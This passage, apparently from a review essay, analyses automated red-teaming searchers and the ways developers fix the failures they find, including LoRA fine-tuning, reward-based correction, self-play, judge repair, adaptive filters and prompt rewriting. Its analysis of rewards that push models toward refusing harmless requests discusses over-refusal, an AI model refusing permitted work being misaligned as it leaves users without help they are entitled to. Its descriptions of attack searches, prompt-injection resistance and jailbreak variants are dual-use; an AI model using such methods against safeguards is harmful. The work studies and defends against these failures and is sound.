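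The result depends on the probability model, and Koren and colleagues set theirs by hand. Their pedestrians, on average, keep walking in the same direction at the same speed, whatever the car does. The team acknowledged that real people's movements could depend on where the car is and how attentive they are. A searcher that uses this model may overestimate how likely a pedestrian is to walk steadily into the path of a car and be hit.

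For text, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, took the likelihood from the target model itself. Their searcher adds a passage to a harmless conversation from Reddit, and the target model continues it. The reward is

α · u(reply) + ζ · u(passage and reply) + γ · log p(passage) / length of the passage

Here u is the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and p is the probability that the target model would have written the passage. The constants α, ζ and γ weight the three terms. The second term is meant to catch texts that are harmful only in combination, but it could also reward the searcher for writing something unsafe itself.

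When the trained searcher wrote the passages, 39% of the replies from the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, were unsafe, compared with 2.6% when an untrained copy of the searcher wrote them. The trained searcher's passages had an average log perplexity of 3.67, against 3.07 for the untrained copy. Log perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values mean more likely text. If these are natural logarithms, the gap of 0.6 makes each token about 1.8 times less likely on average, and a 20-token passage about 160,000 times less likely, though the team described the gap as small.

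The target model's probabilities also probably don't resemble those of real users. Hardy and colleagues included prompts written by people, which had an average log perplexity of 4.28. By this measure, the human-written prompts were less likely than the searcher's text. The people who wrote them were trying to provoke a chatbot, so they don't represent ordinary users either, but the result shows that a model can assign a high probability to text that a person is unlikely to write.

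Hardy and colleagues found that rewarding unsafe replies more strongly relative to likelihood led to less likely passages. The weight can therefore determine which failure a searcher finds. In the example with A and B, suppose the reward is the probability of failure plus γ times the natural logarithm of the share of requests. A earns the higher reward only if γ is above about 0.15. Multiplying the share by the probability of failure instead requires no weight and gives exactly the contribution to the overall failure rate.

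Even with a perfect probability model, the most likely single failure may not belong to the most common failure mode. Suppose one question makes up one in a million requests, while another failure mode consists of ten million differently worded questions that each make up one in a billion. Adaptive stress testing would favour the single question, even though the other failure mode accounts for 1% of all requests. This matters especially for text, where users can ask for the same thing in countless ways.

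### Reweighting the finds

Another approach is to let the searcher look wherever it likes and correct for frequency afterwards. Each trial gets a weight equal to the share of its kind in real requests divided by its share in the search. In the search with 500 trials each, a trial of kind A has a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and one of kind B has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The weighted failure rate is

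(100 × 0.2 + 450 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 2.09%

which is the true rate. This requires an estimate of the shares from real traffic. It also works only if the searcher's inputs within each kind are typical of that kind. If the searcher has learned which questions of kind A fail most often, its failure rate for A will be too high, and developers would need to test randomly chosen requests of kind A instead. And no weight can correct for a kind of request that the searcher never tried.

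### Asking a person

Sagar and colleagues leave the choice of failures to a person who knows where the model will be used, such as an engineer who ignores snow because the car will drive in a tropical city. They say a failure might be ignored because it may be very unlikely in practice or because less may be at stake. A person can weigh both without a probability model, so this remedy takes the least work. It works well when the difference in likelihood is obvious, as with rain and snow in the tropics. It's much harder to guess whether more users will ask for an artist in a classroom or a scientist in an office.

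The summary that this person sees may also mislead them. It converts the searcher's Q-values into probabilities with the formula

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(a′))

where the sum runs over all combinations a′. If two combinations have Q-values of 75 and 70, the first gets a probability 148 times as high as the second, because e⁵ ≈ 148. These probabilities describe how strongly the searcher favours each combination. They contain no information about how often users ask for it, and they greatly exaggerate small differences in score.

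For Stable Diffusion, the team chose to fix the combination with the highest "failure probability" in this sense, a distinctive artist in a research center. They had no data on how often users request such a picture, and such requests are probably rare. Their image experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that the method reduces common failures, however well the fix worked.

People also influence the outcome before the search by choosing which words or conditions to vary. Sagar and colleagues give the example of a legislative body that wants to test an image generator for social bias and would therefore include professions. This is a sensible way to focus on what matters, but the search can't reveal common failures that occur only with words or conditions nobody thought to include.

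### Is what is rare in training also rare in use?

Chen and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion 1.5 fails on some things because it was trained on few examples of them. They measured how often each thing and attribute appeared in a random sample of one million items from LAION-2B-en, the model's training data. Those that the model drew badly were rarer on average.

Chen and colleagues also attributed individual failures to scarce data if the failing combination's frequency was below α times the average for its layer of the search tree. They varied the threshold α. Many of the failures on single things met this standard, but some fairly frequent things, including "badminton" and "sensor", failed as well. They suggest that poor data quality, the difficulty of the task or the design of the model may explain these failures, and caution that adding data may not fix every failure they attribute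 to scarcity.

The threshold is weak evidence by itself, because a few common words can raise the average. If one thing appears in 91 captions and nine others in one each, the average is 10 and nine of the ten things are below it, whether or not the model can draw them. The comparison of average frequencies is more convincing. The sample is probably too small for combinations with several attributes. A combination that appears 1,000 times among two billion items would appear an average of only 0.5 times in a sample of one million.

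If users requested things about as often as those things appear in the training data, this link would mean that the failures found tend to concern rare requests, and fixing them would do little to lower the overall failure rate. But the two frequencies may differ considerably, because captions on the web describe pictures that already exist, while people often use an image generator to get a picture they can't find. The most valuable failures to fix would involve things that are rare in the training data but popular with users.

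*Failure Atlas* can't identify which failures are common in real use, because it gives every word the same weight. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 21% of the things in the vocabulary, but the share of real requests that fail could be different. The vocabulary is broad, covering about 90% of the things and attributes in two benchmarks that the team had not used to build it, but this doesn't show which entries users care about. Although the team screened for implausible pairings, the failures still include unlikely requests such as a sitting zebra and a dusty chopstick. Chen and colleagues suggest going deeper into subjects that are frequent in real use, such as people. Ranking their existing failures by the number of real requests for each would be an easy first step.

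### When a rare failure matters more

Counting failures treats them all as equally bad, which is hard to defend when some cause much more harm than others. If hₖ is the average harm from a failure of kind k, the quantity to reduce is

H = Σ wₖ · pₖ · hₖ

In the example, A causes about 22 times as many failures as B. If a failure in B is more than 22 times as harmful as one in A, B causes more harm overall and deserves attention first. A failure in A might be a picture with a smeared face, and one in B a reply with dangerous medical advice.

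The reward used by Lee and colleagues ignores how severe a failure is. Once the searcher has found a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a more likely one. When Moss and colleagues tested software that predicts an aircraft's path, they used a reward that depends on both the severity and the likelihood of the failure. A similar reward for chatbots would need a scorer that can tell a mildly rude reply from a dangerous one, and a searcher could exploit that scorer's errors too.

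Frequency is an even poorer guide when an attacker chooses the input. An attacker who knows about B can send only B requests and succeed 90% of the time, however rarely ordinary users send them. If attacks raise B's share from 0.1% to 5% of requests, B causes failures in 4.5% of all requests, more than twice as many as A. For prompt injections, developers should give less weight to how common an input has been and more to whether a real attacker could produce it.

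## How a discovered failure becomes a fix

A search produces a list of inputs and the bad outputs they led to. Developers can use this list to fix the system in several ways, which differ in what extra data they need and which part of the system they change. Some change the target model's weights, the numbers that store the strengths of its connections.

| Route | Needed besides the failing inputs | What changes |
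|---|---|---|
| Correct examples | A good output for each input | Target model's weights |
| Reward-based correction | A model that scores outputs | Target model's weights |
| Reinforcement learning on failing inputs | A grader for new replies | Target model's weights |
| Repairing the judge first | Pairs of safe and harmful replies | Reward model's weights, then the target model's |
| Filters | Harmless inputs for contrast | A separate program |
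| Prompt rewriting | A judge that can name the fault | The prompt |
| Continued pretraining | Related text from the training data | The base model's weights, before later training |

### Correct examples

The most direct fix is to fine-tune the target model on failing prompts paired with good outputs. Sagar and colleagues got good pictures for Stable Diffusion from DALL·E 3, an image generator made by OpenAI. They put the worst-rated combination of words into their sentence templates and collected equal numbers of pictures of men and women to correct the skew towards men.

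They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model instead of the model itself. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a second term:

h = W₀x + BAx

Here h is the layer's new output, and training changes only A and B. If W₀ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 4, which Sagar and colleagues used, A has 4 rows and 768 columns, and B has 768 rows and 4 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4 × 768 = 6,144 weights, about 1% as many as W₀.

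A reduces the 768 input numbers to four, and B expands these four back to 768. The addition can therefore respond to only four features of the input and push the output in only four directions. Training it takes little compute, and its limited range suits a narrow correction. Developers can undo the fix by removing BA.

Sagar and colleagues note that LoRA helps the model keep its prior knowledge. But freezing W₀ doesn't stop the model's behaviour from changing on inputs that never caused a failure, because the layer adds BAx for every input. The layer's output stays the same only if an input has none of the four features, and few ordinary inputs will have exactly none.

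The target model may also learn whatever else the good examples have in common. If they all come from DALL·E 3, it may pick up that generator's style and mistakes. The developers of the best available model have no better model to copy from, so they need people to write or select the good outputs.

### Reward-based correction

In reward-based correction, the target model generates a picture, a reward model scores it, and training changes the target model's weights to raise the score. This doesn't require examples of good outputs. DRaFT, one such method for image generators, calculates how each weight affects the score by working backwards through the steps that turn random noise into a picture.

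The trouble is that the score can rise for the wrong reason. When researchers at Google used DRaFT to reduce visual faults, the fine-tuned model sometimes drew an entirely different picture instead of repairing the original. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, therefore confine the change to the faulty part of the picture. Their training maximises the average of

r(I, c) − β · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (I₀ − I)‖

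I₀ is the original model's picture for the prompt c, and I is the new model's picture from the same prompt and random noise. The reward r scores the new picture. The mask M is 1 in the faulty region and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the second term measures only changes outside the faulty region. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for these changes.

If a four-pixel picture has brightness values of 5, 5, 5 and 9 and only the last pixel is faulty, a new picture with values of 5, 5, 5 and 2 has no penalty because it changes only that pixel. One with values of 8, 1, 5 and 2 makes the same repair but also changes two pixels that weren't faulty, by 3 and 4, so its penalty is β × √(3² + 4²) = 5β.

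The mask can come from a model that predicts where a picture is faulty, or from calculating which pixels most affect a classifier's score. The method needs masks only during training. Afterwards, the fine-tuned model produces pictures in the usual way.

The team applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA at rank 64. One experiment aimed to reduce sexualised pictures in response to neutral prompts, and another to reduce visual faults such as distorted fingers. The test prompts for the first experiment came from red teaming and trial users, not from a reinforcement-learning searcher. Each experiment used 100 prompts, and 11 people per prompt compared the new pictures with the original model's. A picture counted as better or worse only if the votes differed by a clear margin.

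| Aim and method | Better on the aim | Worse on the aim | Worse in another respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sexualised, DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Less sexualised, Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |
| Fewer visual faults, DRaFT | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Fewer visual faults, Focus-N-Fix | 56% | 7% | 7% |

In the first two rows, the last column counts pictures that had more visual faults, matched the prompt less well, or both. In the other two rows, it counts only pictures that matched the prompt less well. Confining the change clearly reduced the side effects, but a quarter of the pictures in the first experiment still got worse in another respect.

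The team chose these prompts because the original model did badly on them, so the percentages don't show what happens with ordinary prompts. A separate test on 1,632 general prompts gives some evidence about that. An automatic score for how well pictures match their prompts fell significantly less with Focus-N-Fix than with DRaFT in three categories, including prompts about properties and positions.

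The method works only for faults that have a location in the picture, such as a distorted hand. A poor overall style has no location, nor does a skew across many pictures, and it can be hard to say where a missing object should have been. For faults that affect a picture as a whole, Xing and colleagues suggest a mask that covers the whole picture, which removes the penalty and turns the method back into DRaFT.

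### Reinforcement learning on failing inputs

Text consists of separate tokens, so developers can't trace a score back through a reply as DRaFT does through a picture. They can instead use trial and error, this time with the target model as the agent. The target model generates several replies to each failing input, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reply with the others in its group:

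advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight replies resist an attack and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two good replies an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the target model learns nothing from that input. A model that resists an attack once in 1,000 attempts would produce at least one successful reply in a group of eight less than 1% of the time, so this method works poorly on the failures that are hardest to avoid.

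The reward determines what the target model learns. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an email containing a prompt injection should ignore the injected instruction and still write the summary. A simple reward gives one point for resisting the injection and one for completing the task. Suppose that when the assistant attempts the summary, it does both with probability q and otherwise obeys the injection and earns nothing. Attempting the summary earns 2q points on average and refusing to process the email always earns 1, so training favours refusal whenever q is below one half.

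Giving a point only for doing both removes this incentive, because refusal then earns nothing. But the same rule would be wrong for a harmful request, where refusal is the right response, so the grading has to depend on the kind of input.

### Self-play

Training on a fixed list teaches the target model to withstand attacks that worked on its old version. In self-play, the searcher and the target model train at the same time, so the attacks change as the defence improves. As a game, this is

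min over the target model, max over the searcher: E[F(x, y)]

where x is the searcher's input, y the target model's reply, and F a score for how bad the reply is. The searcher tries to make the average of F as high as possible, and the target model tries to make it as low as possible.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove a guarantee for this game at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. They assume that a plain refusal scores exactly 0 and that only unsafe replies have an F above 0. Their own score has the opposite sign to F.

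The target model could make F equal to 0 on every input by always refusing, so the average of F can't be above 0 at equilibrium. If any input led to an F above 0, the searcher could raise the average above 0 by using only that input. So at equilibrium no input leads to an F above 0, and every reply is safe.

The guarantee defines "safe" only according to the reward model, and it applies only at an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge actual training may not reach. A target model that refuses every request also satisfies the guarantee.

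Rewarding only refusal leads to over-refusal. So does a reward of +1 for a harmless reply and −1 for a harmful one. Refusing always earns +1, but if the classifier wrongly rates 1% of helpful answers as harmful, answering earns 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 on average. Training therefore favours refusal even when a user asks for a cake recipe.

Liu and colleagues address this by including harmless prompts and adding a second reward for refusing only when appropriate. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the target model earns:

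| | Refuses | Answers safely | Gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The searcher's reward is the negative of these values, so it can also gain by making a harmless request look suspicious enough to be refused. It starts each turn from a harmful or harmless prompt and receives a bonus for keeping the prompt in the same category. Without this bonus, it could make every prompt harmful, and the target model could again refuse them all.

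The reward weights still affect how cautious the model becomes. Let q be the probability that an ambiguous prompt is harmful, and assume that an answer is harmful exactly when the prompt is. The average reward is 2q for refusing and 2 − 4q for answering, so refusing has the higher average reward when q is above one third. If the reward for avoiding harm has four times the weight of the other reward, this threshold falls to one sixth.

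In their system, a single language model plays both attacker and defender, with each role's reasoning hidden from the other. This training reduced attack success by up to 95% in models that had already undergone safety training. Because the training can make ordinary conversation worse, the team optionally mixes in fine-tuning on the model's own answers.

### Repairing the judge first

All of these rewards depend on a scorer that may fail on the same prompts as the target model. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, further reinforcement learning makes that reply more likely. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues at Amazon) looks for these shared failures and repairs the reward model before the target model.

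For each hostile prompt, a language model also writes a harmful reply and a safe one. The target model then answers the prompt, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). In parallel, the reward model scores the two prepared replies, which shows whether it would reward the harmful one.

The search assembles prompts from a fixed list of components instead of using a trained agent. After a success, it multiplies the weights of the components involved by up to 1.4 so that it tries them more often. A cap stops any component from dominating.

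If the reward model failed, the case goes into a dataset used to train it to score the safe reply above the harmful one. If the target model failed, the prompt goes into a second dataset, on which the target model then trains with the repaired reward model. If both failed, the case goes into both datasets. Each dataset also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and general examples of helpfulness.

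The target model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The search took nine hours and the repair took four, on eight GPUs. StrongReject and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests, and XSTest measures how often a model wrongly refuses harmless ones.

| Measure | Before | After training on general safety data | After ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe replies, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
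| Wrong refusals, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |

ARES achieved this with 4,000 examples, compared with about 10,800 in the general safety dataset. Another comparison suggests that repairing the reward model contributed to the gain. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the target model, using 3,000 successful attacks, 86% of its HarmBench replies were safe. With the two-stage repair, which used 2,000 examples, 91% were safe.

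The data against over-refusal also made a large difference. Without it, safe replies on StrongReject rose from 97% to 99%, but wrong refusals almost doubled, from 10% to 19%, so a developer who looked only at the safety score would have chosen the worse model.

A second search found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5% before the repair. It draws on the same list of components as the first search, so it can miss the same failures. The team says ARES does not cover long conversations or tool use. They also argue that removing the remaining failures would greatly increase over-refusal, but they report no experiment that tests this.

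### Filters and monitoring

Developers can also leave the target model unchanged and add a filter. An input filter checks a request before it reaches the target model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. Developers can update a filter quickly, and the target model's replies to requests that pass stay the same. But a filter can only block requests or replies, so it can stop a dangerous answer but can't repair a smeared face in a generated image.

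In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well an input filter can adapt after developers see one successful attack of each kind. They used a language model to write 1,000 variations on each attack, aimed at different harmful goals. They then fine-tuned the filter on these variations and on harmless questions from real users, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

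The tests used six kinds of attack and three target models, including GPT-4o. On new attacks of the same kinds, the updated filter cut the attack success rate (the share of attacks that produced a harmful reply) by an average of 99.6%. On unseen, altered versions, it cut the rate by 93.6%. A list of text patterns also worked well on familiar attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more on altered ones. Generating more variations per attack helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

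The updated filter refused harmless questions slightly more often than before. Peng and colleagues caution that the test questions came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. The filter may be fitted to that collection, so it could refuse harmless requests from other users more often than it did in the test.

The method also depends on monitoring, which means checking what users send and receive for new attacks. The experiment assumes that developers can identify a successful attack afterwards. If an attack works 100 times a day and developers take three days to notice it and update the filter, it will have succeeded 300 times by then. That may be tolerable for rude replies, but not when one answer is enough to cause serious harm.

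### Rewriting the prompt

For image generators, developers can instead change the prompt before it reaches the model. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, repair prompts according to what went wrong. (This is Haoyue Liu, not the Mickel Liu of the self-play experiments.) Their method, TARA, has four stages:

1. *Diagnose.* The system splits the prompt into small claims, and a model that can read images checks each one in the first picture.
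2. *Allocate.* Each failed claim gets a repair rule for its type. A wrong count calls for an explicit number of separate objects, and a wrong position for a clearer layout.
3. *Compile.* A language model combines the repairs into one new prompt.
4. *Adopt.* The generator draws one new picture, and the system keeps it only if more claims are correct than before.

Suppose a prompt asks for three green bottles on a shelf and the picture shows two. The colour and position are correct but the count is wrong, so the rewrite focuses on the number. If the next picture shows three brown bottles, the score is no higher, so the system returns the original.

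On the DSG benchmark, an average of 68.3% of claims were correct across four image generators with the original prompts, compared with 70.8% with an earlier rewriting method and 76.4% with TARA. However, the judge that chose which picture to keep also measured the result, so its mistakes could inflate TARA's score. When four other judges rescored the pictures from DSG and a second benchmark, TARA's average lead over the earlier method shrank from 4.1 points to between 2.4 and 3.2. The improvement is probably real but smaller than the main figures show.

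The generator's weights don't change, so the failure remains for anyone who uses it without the rewriting system. Every request also needs a diagnosis, and TARA generated an average of 1.64 pictures per prompt. Its reported time was 16.0 seconds per prompt, against 13.7 with no rewriting. That is hard to reconcile with the number of pictures, because 1.64 pictures at 13.7 seconds each should take about 22 seconds.

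TARA finds faults one request at a time, so it doesn't need a searcher. A search could still reduce the work by identifying kinds of prompts that rarely fail, so that TARA can skip the diagnosis for them.

### Repairing the base model

A model may fail because it never learned a skill that later training relies on. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) try to teach the missing skill through continued pretraining, which means training the base model on more text before reinforcement learning begins. The failures in their study come from the model's own attempts to solve problems during reinforcement learning, rather than from a separate searcher that looks for inputs that make it fail.

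They first run reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and general knowledge, and look for short phrases that predict a wrong answer. For each phrase g they calculate

a(g) = share of attempts containing g that end in a correct answer

Attempts by OLMo2-1B, a small model, were correct only 5.6% of the time when they contained "Let's recheck". The phrase marks a point from which the model rarely recovers, though it doesn't cause the mistake. Wang and Chen collected passages containing such phrases from the pretraining data, trained the base model on 35 million tokens of them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They trained a control model on the same amount of text, retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

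The targeted text beat the control in 10 of 11 settings, but the comparison with no extra text is less favourable. These are some of the final accuracies:

| Model, test and timing of the extra text | No extra text | Neutral text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, school mathematics, early | 37.4% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| OLMo2-1B, school mathematics, late | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| OLMo2-1B, mixed questions, late | 52.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
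| Qwen3-4B, mixed questions, late | 72.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% |

"Early" means before mid-training and "late" means after it. Mid-training is a stage of further training on selected text that follows the main pretraining. In the first row, the model does 2.0 points better with the targeted text than with the neutral text, but only 0.8 points better than with no extra text. Results vary by about one point between repeated runs, and most settings had only one run. In the third row, the model would have done better without any extra text.

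The repair worked better for missing skills than for bad habits. Before the repair, Qwen3-4B failed in all 56 attempts containing "the inverse of A", an operation on matrices. Afterwards, it succeeded in about half of 2,219 such attempts. OLMo2-1B's success rate after writing "Let's recheck" rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%, although the model used the phrase far more often after the repair. Wang and Chen therefore caution that the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to fixing the diagnosed weaknesses alone.

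Training on more text can also make a model much worse. Before reinforcement learning, training on 35 million tokens raised Qwen3-4B's average on eight mathematics and science tests from 37.5% to 40.5%, while training on a billion tokens lowered it to 18.8%.

The failures a searcher finds could guide the same kind of repair. For example, if an image generator fails on objects that are rare in its training data, developers could add captioned pictures of those objects. But Wang and Chen tested only text models. Their method also requires developers to repeat the reinforcement learning after changing the base model, so it is better suited to filling a gap in the next version than to fixing a failure that users are encountering now.

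## Whether a fix removes failures or moves them

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model uses for many inputs, so correcting one failure mode can create another. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score for each animal and picks the animal with the highest score. A dark photograph of a husky scores 2.0 for "husky" and 1.8 for "wolf", so the classifier gets it right. Its developers then fine-tune it on dark photographs of wolves that it had misclassified. If this adds 0.5 to the wolf score of every dark photograph, the classifier will recognise more wolves, but the husky photograph will score 2.3 for "wolf" and be misclassified, which the developers will miss if they test only on wolves.

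### What "reduced failures" leaves out

Sagar and colleagues give a formal definition of success. Let A* be the conditions under which the user wants fewer failures, θ the original weights and θ* the weights after fine-tuning. Failures are reduced if

E[Δ(θ*) | A*] < E[Δ(θ) | A*]

where E is the average over all inputs in the dataset and Δ is the discrepancy in score. Both sides cover only the conditions in A*. For Stable Diffusion, the team fixed one of 27 word combinations, so the other 26 have no bearing on whether the fix counts as a success.

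Suppose users send an image generator 100 requests for each of four combinations:

| Combination | Failures before the fix | Failures after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Artist in a research center | 60 | 15 |
| Artist in an office | 20 | 20 |
| Scientist in a research center | 20 | 35 |
| Scientist in an office | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

The developers chose to fix the artist in a research center, but the generator still fails exactly as often overall as it did before. If every failure has a discrepancy of 5 and every success has none, the average for this combination falls from 3.0 to 0.75, which meets the definition. The fix also passes a replay test, because at least 45 of the 60 requests that failed now succeed. The highest failure rate of any combination has also fallen, from 60% to 50%.

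The model could also be failing more often after the fix, depending on what users ask for. If 50% of requests are for scientists in offices, 10% are for artists in research centers, and 20% are for each of the other two combinations, the overall failure rate rises from 24% to 37.5%.

### What changed in the repaired models

Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned six models and then looked at what the searcher found in them. In the three that generate pictures or text, the leading failure, the one the searcher favoured most, changed each time:

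| Target model | Leading failure before the fix | Leading failure after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | Distinctive artist in a research center | Distinctive scientist in a corporate office |
| BART | Deleting a random word | Repeating a random word |
| T5 | Repeating a random word | Removing punctuation |

For BART and T5, two language models that summarise text, the searcher chose among 16 ways to alter a text, such as adding misspellings or changing verb tenses.

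Sagar and colleagues also counted the men and women in Stable Diffusion's pictures. There were 1.65 men for every woman before the fix and 1.16 after it. The number of ambiguous pictures, in which poor quality or an obstruction makes the person's gender hard to tell, fell by 43%. The team also reports that overall picture quality improved, but gives no score for it.

The other three models were image classifiers. The team retrained only the final layer of each, with a low learning rate, to keep accuracy high and leave the rest of the failure map unchanged. Afterwards, the searcher found fewer failures in all three. The difference was smallest for EfficientNet, the most accurate of them, which had fewer failures to begin with. In EfficientNet, the targeted failure became less frequent, but smaller peaks appeared at other settings of rotation, darkness and saturation. Sagar and colleagues say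 these settings might be unlikely to occur, but don't estimate the probability.

Displacement means that another combination fails more often after the fix than before. A new leading failure doesn't prove this, because some combination always has the highest failure rate. Once developers fix the worst one, the second-worst takes its place even if its failure rate hasn't changed. To check for displacement, the team would have needed the failure rate of every combination before and after the fix, measured with the same number of pictures each time. The searcher's counts can't provide these rates because they also depend on how often it tried each combination.

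The leading failure may change even when the target model does not. In their October 2024 paper, Sagar and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion v1-4 with three learning algorithms, and the failure with the highest reward was a different combination for each. At least two algorithms must have missed the worst combination. Training several searchers on the original model from different random starts would have shown how much the leading failure varies by chance.

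### How much the gender result shows

Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the balanced DALL·E 3 pictures, then reported the gender ratio for "the prompts of interest". If these were the prompts behind the training pictures, the result is a replay test and mainly shows that Stable Diffusion can imitate a balanced set of pictures. The paper is not entirely clear on this point, because its main text gives the distinctive artist as the failure to fix, but the training label and the sample training prompts use "unique artist".

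The team gives no gender ratio for the other combinations, so the fix might have reduced the skew for professors in classrooms, made no difference, or made it worse. The team trained without regularisation images, which are ordinary pictures of the same general subject that developers can add to the training set to limit unwanted changes. This made side effects more likely, so a count by gender for the other professions would have been especially useful.

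The paper doesn't give the number of pictures behind the ratios, and the change is small enough for this to matter. With 100 clear pictures from each model, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the fix had no effect. About 250 clear pictures from each would make chance an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard.

The fall in ambiguous pictures makes the ratio even harder to interpret. Suppose the original model drew 1,000 pictures, of which 200 were ambiguous, 498 showed men and 302 showed women. A 43% fall in ambiguous pictures would make 86 more people recognisable as men or women. If these were all women whom the original model had drawn too poorly to identify, the ratio of men to women would fall from 1.65 to 1.28, even though the model drew no more women than before. This is an extreme case. The real size of the effect depends on the share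 of ambiguous pictures, which the paper doesn't give.

The experiment also lacked a control, such as a second copy of Stable Diffusion v1-4 fine-tuned on balanced DALL·E 3 pictures of a randomly chosen combination. DALL·E 3 is the more capable generator, so fine-tuning on its pictures of almost any person might produce clearer faces. If the second copy had improved as much as the first, the search would have contributed nothing to the gain.

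Sagar and colleagues' October 2024 paper, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, gives the same results as the original paper (1.65, 1.16 and 43%). Yet it describes training for 10 passes through the data in batches of four, compared with 4 passes in batches of two in the original. A new experiment would almost certainly have produced slightly different numbers, so the later paper is best read as repeating the original result, not as an independent replication.

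### Rewards that are hard to interpret

Sagar and colleagues' evidence that BART and T5 improved is a drop in the searcher's total reward, from 13,584.5 to −10,077 for BART and from 115,317 to −276,394 for T5. They say this drop shows better BLEU scores, meaning more overlap with human-written summaries.

The paper gives the reward as (1 − BLEU) × length, which can't be negative if BLEU is on its usual scale of 0 to 1. For searches that make small changes step by step, the paper gives another formula, (1 − BLEU) − steps. This can produce negative totals, but it can't be positive once the searcher has taken a step, so it doesn't explain the large positive totals before the fix.

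The team most likely used a BLEU scale of 0 to 100, so a 50-word summary with a score of 6.5 would have a reward of (1 − 6.5) × 50 = −275. But a positive total on this scale means that the average BLEU score before the fix, weighted by length, was below 1 out of 100. The original outputs would have shared almost no word sequences with the human summaries. Fine-tuning may then have simply taught the models to write in the style of the dataset, which would be a general improvement rather than the repair of a particular failure.

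The size of the drop is a poor measure of how much the summaries improved, because the reward also depends on length. If the score stays at 6.5 but the summary grows from 50 to 100 words, the reward falls from −275 to −550.

AlexNet, the least accurate of the classifiers, had the opposite problem. The searcher found fewer failures after the fix but earned a higher total reward. For a wrong answer, the reward is roughly

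K × ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the classifier's confidence in its answer and K is a constant. For a correct answer, the reward is −1. Fewer mistakes can therefore earn the searcher more if the classifier makes them with greater confidence. With K = 1, ten mistakes at 60% confidence give a total of about 4.1. If the classifier then gets five of these pictures right and the other five wrong at 90% confidence, the total rises to about 6.0, although the number of failures has halved.

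Sagar and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. AlexNet fails throughout the space of possible changes, so fixing the worst setting doesn't ensure that the model improves overall. Both explanations may be true. A rise in confident mistakes would be a problem for any system that checks only the answers the classifier is unsure about.

### How far the failure map moved

Sagar and colleagues measured the change in the failure map with the Wasserstein distance. One can picture each map as a pile of earth spread over the possible conditions. The distance is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other:

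W(P, Q) = min Σ γ(x, y) · d(x, y)

Here P and Q are the two maps, γ(x, y) is the share of the earth that moves from condition x to condition y, and d(x, y) is the distance between them. The minimum is over all ways of turning P into Q.

Suppose an image classifier's failures occur at three levels of darkness. Before a fix, 60% of them are at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 10% at level 3. Afterwards, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. Moving half of the failures by two levels turns the first map into the second with the least total movement, so the distance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Undoing the fix would also give a distance of 1, so the distance doesn't show which version is better.

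The distance can also be zero after a large improvement. If a fix removes nine out of ten failures at every level, each level's share of the failures stays the same. The maps that Sagar and colleagues draw have the same property, because they turn the searcher's Q-values into probabilities that add up to 1. If a fix lowers all the Q-values by the same amount, the probabilities don't change.

The distance is more useful for locating a change. For the classifiers, the team measured it within different radii of the repaired setting. As the radius grew, the distance generally rose and then fell, and the team concluded that fine-tuning affected nearby settings more than distant ones. This would be reassuring about side effects far from the repair, but the numbers are hard to check. The text describes a single distance between the original and fine-tuned maps, while the table gives two values for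 each radius, one labelled as the original model's and one as the fine-tuned model's (3.08 and 7.92 for AlexNet at a radius of 1).

For Stable Diffusion, the distance between the maps before and after the fix was 0.00134. Elsewhere, the team describes the rewards from human raters and from CLIP, the automatic scorer, as "a close match" at a distance of 0.0011. If the two numbers are on the same scale, fine-tuning changed the map only slightly more than switching from human raters to CLIP would. The scale is uncertain because the distance depends on how far apart two combinations are, which the paper doesn't define for words such as "artist" and "scientist".

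### Measuring the distance to a target

A distance can show improvement if one end of it is the desired result. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, apply this idea to biases in image generators. For each bias, such as gender or age, they choose a target distribution, usually an even split. They then calculate

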